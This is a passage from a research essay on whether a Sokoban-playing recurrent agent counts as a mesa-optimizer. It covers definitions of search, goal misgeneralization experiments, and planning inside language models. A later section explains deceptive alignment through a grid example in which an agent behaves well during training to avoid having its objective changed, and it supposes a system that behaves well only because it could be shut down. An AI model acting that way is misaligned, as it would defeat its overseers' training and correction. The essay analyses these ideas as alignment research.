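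One reader objected that a "direct optimizer", something that chooses actions to optimize an objective, sounds almost exactly like what *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) calls an optimizer. This seems right, so the direct side of the distinction between direct and amortized optimization can't settle a case that the original definition leaves open. The amortized side is more useful because it names what the base optimizer usually produces. A mesa-optimizer is then the surprising case in which amortized training yields a network that does some direct optimization of its own. Another reader warned against assuming that direct optimization requires recurrence, since there are so many possible feedforward networks that some may do it too. TreeQN is an example of how that could work.

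### New layouts and new objectives

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has a more demanding notion called general search, a process that takes in a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the objective. Gradient descent is a good example because it works on almost any smooth function.

Ivan Vendrov, who argued that gradient descent doesn't select for inner search, uses "search" differently. He considers a program more search-like the more it enumerates possible actions and evaluates their consequences. Wentworth replied that this is only brute force, an extremely inefficient way to search, and that better methods do little of it. The two agree about A* and gradient descent but disagree about people, who may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities on a hard problem and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies. Vendrov considers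 that kind of reasoning not very search-like, while Wentworth considers it the most advanced form of search.

Vendrov and Wentworth also disagree about whether Gauss–Jordan elimination, a method for solving linear equations, counts as search. Given x + y = 5 and x − y = 1, you add the equations to get 2x = 6, so x = 3 and y = 2. Vendrov finds it strange to call this search because the method never tries out a candidate answer. But it works for a very broad class of problems, and Wentworth accepts that he uses "search" and a narrow sense of "optimization" as near synonyms. When another reader objected that Wentworth's description would include lookup tables, the reply was that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems.

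The DRC agent does moderately well by Vendrov's standard, since it extends several routes and drops some of them. By Wentworth's standard, the outcome depends on how broad the class of problems has to be. The agent accepts an enormous number of layouts, and each includes the positions of the targets, so in a limited sense the input specifies where the boxes should go. But the kind of objective is always the same. The input can't specify that a particular box should go on a particular target, that all the boxes should stay off the targets, or that the player should visit every square. A* could handle any of these objectives if only its goal test were changed.

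Bush and colleagues' steering experiments are the closest anyone has come to giving the agent a new objective by editing its activations, but the steering vectors changed the agent's route to solving a level while its objective stayed the same. The experiments do establish that the plan can be edited separately and that the rest of the network adjusts to the edit. A system that could take new objectives would need something like this, as well as an editable goal.

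A more direct test would make the network represent a target on an empty square. In the FAR.AI agent, this would mean editing both the channels that mark targets and the signals that the encoder sends directly to the path channels. Otherwise, input from the real board would keep conflicting with the edit. If the agent then built a route to the false target and left a box there, the internal edit would have changed the location of its goal. That would be a small case of what Flint calls retargetability, where a tiny physical change gives an optimizing system a different target. A robot with a stored destination has this property, unlike a ball rolling into a valley.

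Even a successful result would fall well short of general search, because target positions already change from level to level. Asking the agent to keep boxes *away* from targets would be a real change of objective, and there is reason to expect it to fail. The network builds routes backwards from targets and stabilizes the ones that connect, so much of its objective is in the weights that do the planning, and changing that objective would require rewriting much of the planner.

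### Agents that learn while they act

Besides the DRC agent, people have called other model-free recurrent networks mesa-optimizers. In 2016, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained recurrent networks on families of related tasks and found that the networks kept improving at a new task with their weights fixed. A group at OpenAI published similar work. Hubinger and colleagues regarded these experiments as the closest existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers.

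The simplest task is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two arms that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each episode uses a new machine. The network receives its past choices and their rewards as input, and it learns to try both arms and then favour the better one. Suppose one arm pays 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the network has to find out which is which. Each win on the left arm, or loss on the right, multiplies the odds that the left arm is the good one by 0.9/0.1 = 9. After two such results the odds are 81 to 1. A network that keeps this tally in its hidden state will soon earn close to 0.9 per pull.

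Some alignment researchers called it mesa-optimization when one learning algorithm produced another, because a learning algorithm is a kind of optimization algorithm. Demski uses the separate term "mesa-learning" and notes that mesa-learning may or may not involve search.

A network with frozen weights also improves if it follows a much cruder rule, staying with an arm after a win and switching after a loss. Its first pull is a guess, worth 0.5 on average. After that, it is at the good arm 90% of the time, because the good arm wins 90% of the time and the bad arm loses 90% of the time. The average payout rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The rule uses only the last pull and compares no options, so improvement within an episode is not evidence of search.

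Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, made the general form of this argument in 2020, after a post by Adam Scholl drew attention to the DeepMind work. When an environment hides something relevant, the best policy has to depend on past observations. Training by reward tends to find good policies, so it is unsurprising when it finds one that depends on them. Shah compared it to a network that plays Pong and uses the ball's position to move the paddle. The DeepMind result is almost no evidence about whether the weights encode a search algorithm, and Hubinger agreed that it was not new evidence for mesa-optimization.

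Scholl was not convinced. Researchers had also tested agents of this kind on mazes, and he found it hard to imagine how an agent could find exits quickly and reliably without doing something that could reasonably be called searching. He joked that he had become a "search panpsychist", after the philosophical view that everything has a mind, and worried that the usual notion of search is deceptively narrow. Shah replied that on this view any generally intelligent policy trained by reinforcement learning is a mesa-optimizer by definition. The probability of mesa-optimization is then about 1, and no experiment can change it.

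Part of this disagreement comes from where the search takes place. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* uses the example of a pile of rocks. One can search the pile itself (the territory) with a balance scale, or weigh the rocks, enter their masses in a spreadsheet (the map) and search that. The second method has more ways to go wrong, such as recording a mass incorrectly or confusing which rock a row refers to. A bandit agent pulls real levers and gets real payouts, and an agent exploring an unfamiliar maze walks down real corridors. Both may be searching, but they search in the territory, and the original definition requires the search to be internal.

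The DRC agent has less reason to search by acting in the environment, because it can see the whole board and a wrong push may be permanent. It tries out routes in its hidden state instead, so its plans can fail if its internal representation of the board is wrong. When researchers altered its activations near a wall, it planned a route straight through the wall. Because it searches internally, the DRC agent is therefore a better candidate for a mesa-optimizer than the bandit agents. The case for the bandit agents rested mainly on behaviour, and researchers would have to examine their internals to find out whether they contain anything comparable.

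### The definitions compared

| Definition | What it requires | Verdict on the DRC agent | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2019) | Internal search with an explicitly represented objective | Yes on a loose reading of "explicitly" | The criterion is spread across the network |
| Optimizing system | Robust movement towards a small target set | Yes, together with the board | It solves nearly all ordinary levels and recovers from some disturbances |
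| Intentional stance | Treating it as having goals is a good way to understand it | Yes, on ordinary levels | Its play fits a simple goal |
| Selection | Constructing options, with feedback on each | In part | It retracts blocked routes but doesn't measure length |
| Mesa-controller | Effective, non-myopic steering by any means | Yes | It plans dozens of moves ahead |
| Direct optimization | Choosing actions by the utility of trajectories | In part | Its return estimate doesn't affect its choice of route |
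| Search as enumeration | Listing possible actions and evaluating consequences | To a moderate degree | It extends several routes and drops some that fail |
| General search | Accepting problems or objectives from a broad class | No, unless Sokoban layouts are broad enough | It takes new layouts, but its kind of goal is fixed |
| "Search panpsychism" | Capable behaviour | Yes, trivially | So would any capable policy |

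## What a wrong classification would mean for inner alignment arguments

Whether the DRC agent is a mesa-optimizer matters mainly because the concept belongs to an argument about risk. The argument concerns systems that pursue the wrong goal although their designers rewarded the right one. In the version that Hubinger and colleagues developed, it has three premises:

1. Training can produce a mesa-optimizer.
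2. Its objective can differ from the training objective while agreeing with it on the training data.
3. On other data, it competently pursues its own objective.

If all three premises are true, a correct reward function is not enough to make a trained system safe. Misclassifying the DRC agent would mostly affect the first premise, so how much the error matters depends on how much of the argument relies on that premise.

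### The red-door maze

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the later premises with an agent that learns to find doors in mazes. All the doors in the training mazes happen to be red. Two objectives then fit the training data equally well:

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, 0 otherwise

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, 0 otherwise

The programmers reward the agent with O_base. If they had used O_alt instead, the return from every training episode and every change to the weights would have been the same. Only the inductive biases of the network and the training method can favour one objective over the other.

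The agent is then tested in mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If it goes to the doors, it is robustly aligned. If it goes to the red objects, it is "pseudo-aligned", meaning that its objective matched the training objective only on the training data. It might also wander and reach neither, in which case it is no longer competently pursuing anything.

The example doesn't depend on how the agent navigates. A network that builds several routes and keeps one could end up at the red object, and so could a network that turns towards red whenever red is in view.

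| Premise | Does it need explicit search? | Evidence from the DRC agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training can produce a mesa-optimizer | Yes, by definition | Supports it on a loose reading of "explicitly represented" |
| The objective can differ but agree in training | No, a goal inferred from behaviour is enough | The values in its path channels leave out a route's length, which the reward penalizes, though shorter routes usually connect first and win |
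| It competently pursues that objective elsewhere | No, though search makes this more likely | Untested: its known failures on unfamiliar levels look like failures of skill |

Search gives some support to the third premise. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to follow its objective more reliably in new conditions, because it computes its behaviour from that objective. A set of reflexes tuned to the training mazes might instead stop working in those conditions.

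A Sokoban version of the red-door maze could place every target beside a wall in the training levels and in the open in the test levels. An agent that had learned the wrong goal would push boxes to empty squares along the walls, and researchers could use the path channels to see where its routes began. The published studies of the DRC agent did not include a test like this.

### Harm without search

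Matthew Barnett, who had already argued that the term "mesa-optimizer" was too narrow, gave a concrete case in *Malign generalization without internal search*. A program learns to land a spacecraft on the moon. The real sign of a landing pad is a pair of flags, but in training every pad is also painted red. The program learns three rules:

| Where the red ground is | Left thruster | Right thruster |
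|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander will steer skilfully into the crater. It compares no alternatives and has no measure of success, so it is not a mesa-optimizer under the original definition, but it still fails in the way the second and third premises describe.

Three thruster rules can't do much damage, an objection Barnett anticipated. He imagined a larger program of the same form whose rules call powerful subroutines, such as one that proves theorems or one that computes the fastest route to Paris. Some subroutines would search, but the failure would come from the outer rules that decide which subroutine to run.

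Hubinger answered that this is still optimization, with an objective that depends on which rule applies. He also thought that a system needs optimization to get capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk, though he was "pretty uncertain". Barnett replied that one can describe any program, even a calculator, as maximizing something, and that such a description explains nothing about how the program works. A transparency tool that looked for one well-defined objective would fail on his agent. Barnett has the stronger argument about whether harm is possible. Hubinger's claim about capability is empirical, and the lunar lander is too simple to test it.

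Hubinger's own terminology leaves room for Barnett's case. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), he reserved "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers and used "objective robustness" for the wider problem. A system is objective robust if the goal it appears to pursue stays in line with its training objective. The terms fit together as follows:

- Inner alignment implies objective robustness.
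- Objective robustness and outer alignment (a training objective that captures what people want) together imply intent alignment.
- Intent alignment and capability robustness (staying competent in new conditions) together imply that the system does nothing people would judge to be bad.

A system without search can fail at objective robustness, although inner alignment doesn't apply to it. If the DRC agent turned out not to be a mesa-optimizer, any wrong goal it had would be just as wrong, but it would be classified as a failure of objective robustness instead of inner alignment.

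In the discussion of that post, a reader asked about a policy that is a "bag of heuristics" but systematically leads to bad outcomes. Hubinger said he probably wouldn't count it as a mesa-optimizer unless the heuristics guided a planning process. The DRC agent's heuristics seem to guide one, so his remark supports counting the agent as a mesa-optimizer.

### Goal misgeneralization, from CoinRun to 2026

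Researchers studying agents that learn wrong goals have mostly not examined whether those agents use search. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the first demonstrations of such agents. The best-known one uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

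The agents were feedforward networks, without memory between moves. Including random coin positions in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization entirely by behaviour. They compare two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. One treats it as an agent pursuing some reward function R, and the other as a device d that follows a fixed policy:

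p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices

Here η is each possibility's prior weight. If the system earns little reward but the agent explanation makes its path more probable, the system has misgeneralized its goal. The researchers checked this on paths through a small grid. The probability that the system was an agent was 0.9999 for a path that led reliably to the goal's old location, and 0.0674 for a policy that had memorized one path and got stuck when its starting square changed.

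The coin results are easy to misread without a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its way. The agent's 3.63-point advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than seeking the coin.

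*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Under its definition, a system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task well. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal and not the intended one. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally.

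One example in "Goal Misgeneralization" is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten sample dialogues in which the model asked for the values of two unknown letters and then evaluated an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked "What's 6?" before answering. Another example is an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than random play, even though its observations included the penalties.

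Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as a type of goal misgeneralization, while Langosco and colleagues treat the two as distinct and write that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". Treating them as distinct fits the original definition of mesa-optimization better, because a mesa-optimizer can have exactly the right objective.

These early experiments showed that goal misgeneralization can happen, but not how often. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this limit, since they designed many of their examples to produce it. Later work is more systematic. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training methods that reduce an agent's worst shortfall from the best possible score. It also checks whether low scores come from a wrong goal rather than lost skill. In one game, the agent needs keys to open chests and earns reward only for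 the chests. The test levels have at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake. The results suggest that the agents kept enough skill to pursue this wrong goal.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, came close to running the red-door maze on a large scale. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, in one or two stages of training with a different object in most second stages. Then they put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and counted which it reached first. They tested whether a single score per object could explain an agent's choices through the rule

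P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agents chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required the agents to choose consistently between objects they had never seen together.

Earlier goals also left traces. Brown and Young model an object's value as the sum of values for its features. In this model, training on a goal changes the values of that goal's features until the sum reaches a fixed level. An invented example with a level of 4, in which all features learn equally fast, has an agent train on red diamonds and then on red crosses:

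| | Red | Diamond | Cross | Value of a red diamond | Value of a red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After red diamonds | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| After red crosses | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

When the second stage begins, red crosses are already worth 2, so red and cross gain only 1 each. The finished agent reaches every red cross in its training mazes but would choose a red diamond over a red cross. Brown and Young observed both effects in their real agents: values from the first stage persisted, and a shared feature held back the learning of new ones.

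They also found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So we can't say in general whether an agent trained to reach red doors would pursue red things or doors.

Brown and Young analysed the agents' choices but did not look for search inside the networks, some of which may contain it. Their results are therefore good evidence for behavioural versions of the second and third premises, but are not evidence for or against the first. The same applies to emergent misalignment, a newer failure in which fine-tuning a language model on something narrow, such as harmful advice, makes it misaligned much more broadly. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups this failure with goal misgeneralization.

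### If the agent is wrongly called a mesa-optimizer

Most directly, a false positive would make the first premise look settled. Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have answered the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Even if they are right, their example comes from an architecture and a puzzle that suit planning unusually well. They are more careful about other systems, writing that modern AI agents appear to reason but that it is "unresolved" whether these agents internally optimize a goal.

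The label also encourages people to look for a single objective, stored in one place, that they could read and edit. An agent trained on CoinRun shows how this can mislead. The natural place to look for the agent's goal is its critic. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level and that the coin made no discernible difference to them. Anyone reading the goal from the critic would conclude that the agent was trying to reach the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. Its behaviour and its value estimates therefore fitted two different goals, neither of which was to get the coin.

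The DRC agent's critic could mislead people in the same way, because the agent doesn't use it to choose routes. In his exchange with Barnett, Hubinger said he was most concerned about agents whose objective and optimization depend heavily on each other, with the objective changing as the agent optimizes. The DRC agent is a mild case of this, because the same weights do the planning and hold the criterion for choosing between routes, but those weights stay fixed while the agent plays.

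A more serious mistake would be to treat a puzzle-solving agent as evidence about deceptive alignment. Hubinger and colleagues use this term for a mesa-optimizer that behaves well in training only because training would otherwise change its objective. Their example is an agent on a 3×3 grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It plays five episodes, and training can change it only after the first two.

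| Strategy | What training does | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|
| Go to B at once | Replaces the agent's objective with A | 1 |
| Go to A twice, then to B | Leaves the objective alone | 3 |

An agent that understood this arrangement would score better on its own objective by behaving well until training ended. Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for such behaviour beyond being a mesa-optimizer.

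| Condition | The DRC agent |
|---|---|
| Its objective extends across changes to its weights | Its plans reach about 50 moves ahead, within a single level |
| It models the fact that training selects it for a particular objective | It receives only the board, which contains nothing about training |
| It expects the threat of modification to end | No known channel represents such a threat |

The DRC agent has shown none of these conditions. The second is the furthest out of its reach, because a system needs some source of information about its own training. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an advanced system might infer this from data about AI technology or from the kinds of task it receives. Language models' training data includes a great deal of text about how people train language models, so it is much easier to imagine them meeting the condition. A Sokoban network provides no evidence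 about whether they do.

### If the agent is wrongly denied the label

A false negative would deprive researchers of a test case. To check whether a tool can find a goal inside a network, they need a network whose workings they already understand fairly well. Taufeeque and colleagues believe their description of the network they studied is the most detailed of any network of its complexity.

It has already exposed a weakness in one common tool. Researchers tried to change the agent's move by editing its plan, either through the path channels or through probes trained to read the same information.

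| What they edited | Success through channels | Success through a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Planned box movements | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Planned agent movements | 53.2% | 20.7% |

They attribute the difference to probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A tool for finding goals could likewise give weight to channels that merely correlate with a goal, and this would be hard to notice in a network that nobody has reverse-engineered.

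Rohin Shah doubted that examples like this teach much about the systems that matter. In a critical review of the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, he listed attempts to create examples of learned search among the less useful projects it had encouraged. He also dismissed two proposed experiments because he thought their results would not generalize from small environments to large ones. His doubts reflected a broader disagreement. He thought Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a trained network, however messy it looks, has something like a program at its core, which could be expected to contain an explicit search algorithm. He didn't believe this of neural networks or human minds.

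FAR.AI's research programme amounts to a reply, although the team did not present it as one. Taufeeque and colleagues called their first Sokoban study a step towards detecting mesa-optimizers automatically, understanding their goals, and changing those goals or the planning that serves them. If the programme works, its methods will apply to larger systems even if the algorithm found in the Sokoban agent does not.

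The analysis of the weights counts somewhat against Shah's broader view, because this network has something like a program at its core. But researchers could find that program because the network is small and its memory is shaped like the board. His doubt about generalizing from small cases is still reasonable. That doubt would weaken if a tool developed on the DRC agent found a goal in a network that nobody had analysed by hand.

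People might also infer that a system is safe because it lacks textbook search. The lunar lander shows why this inference is wrong, and the DRC agent is a more realistic example. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that when a planner's reward model is biased, a better model of the world can make things worse by helping the system plan more competently towards the wrong goal. FAR.AI's researchers made a comparable improvement when they strengthened some of the DRC agent's weights so that its plans reached across much larger boards. The edit did not change the goal of those plans, so it would also have extended the plans of an agent that had learned to push boxes to the wrong squares.

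The same paper uses a category that suits this agent, "internally-represented goals". It includes both explicitly learned reward models and implicitly learned representations that play a similar role in model-free systems. This category may be more useful for the inner alignment argument than "mesa-optimizer", because it keeps the idea of a goal inside the system that one might find and change, but doesn't require a separate component that scores plans.

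Some researchers expect that large AI systems won't contain explicit search, because search is less computationally efficient than heuristics. If they are right, the first premise is false for the systems people worry about most, and the argument in its original form fails for them. Goal misgeneralization would still be possible, and behavioural tests would still have their main limitation, which Shah and colleagues illustrate with two imaginary systems. One does its task as intended, and the other pursues a different goal but behaves well because it knows that people might shut it down. They behave identically throughout training, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the systems.

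### Planning in language models

The 2026 evidence from inside language models is mixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studies planning that a model does not write out. To count as planning, the model must have an internal representation of a word or idea that both causes it to produce that word later and shapes the words that come before it.

The simplest test is a sentence beginning "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so a model must already represent "accountant" to choose correctly between "a" and "an". Among Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the smallest always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" reliably. The researchers found internal features for the planned word. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in models that had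 chosen "a".

Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead. Earlier work at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme such as "rabbit" in advance and wrote the line to lead to it. The Qwen models often identified a rhyme early but seldom wrote the line to fit it.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters on the same rhyming task. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and did so better in larger models. The researchers then replaced those activations with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though the rhyme information was also present at their line breaks, because these models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they needed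 it.

These findings concern plans and provide almost no evidence about objectives. Neither study looked for a model that compares several candidate plans and keeps the one that scores best, which the first premise requires. Both studies also used open models of moderate size, and the leading systems of late 2026 may work differently. Hanna and Ameisen's results suggest that planning increases with scale, so weak planning in the smaller models is little evidence that larger models plan weakly too.

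A definition based on internal structure only works for systems whose structure people can describe. Describing the DRC agent's structure took years of work, though the network is tiny. Taufeeque and colleagues contrast their analysis of the weights, which applies to every input, with Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which explains the model's behaviour one prompt at a time. Prompt-level explanations can show that a model planned a particular rhyme, but applying the 2019 definition requires knowing how the model selects its outputs in general.
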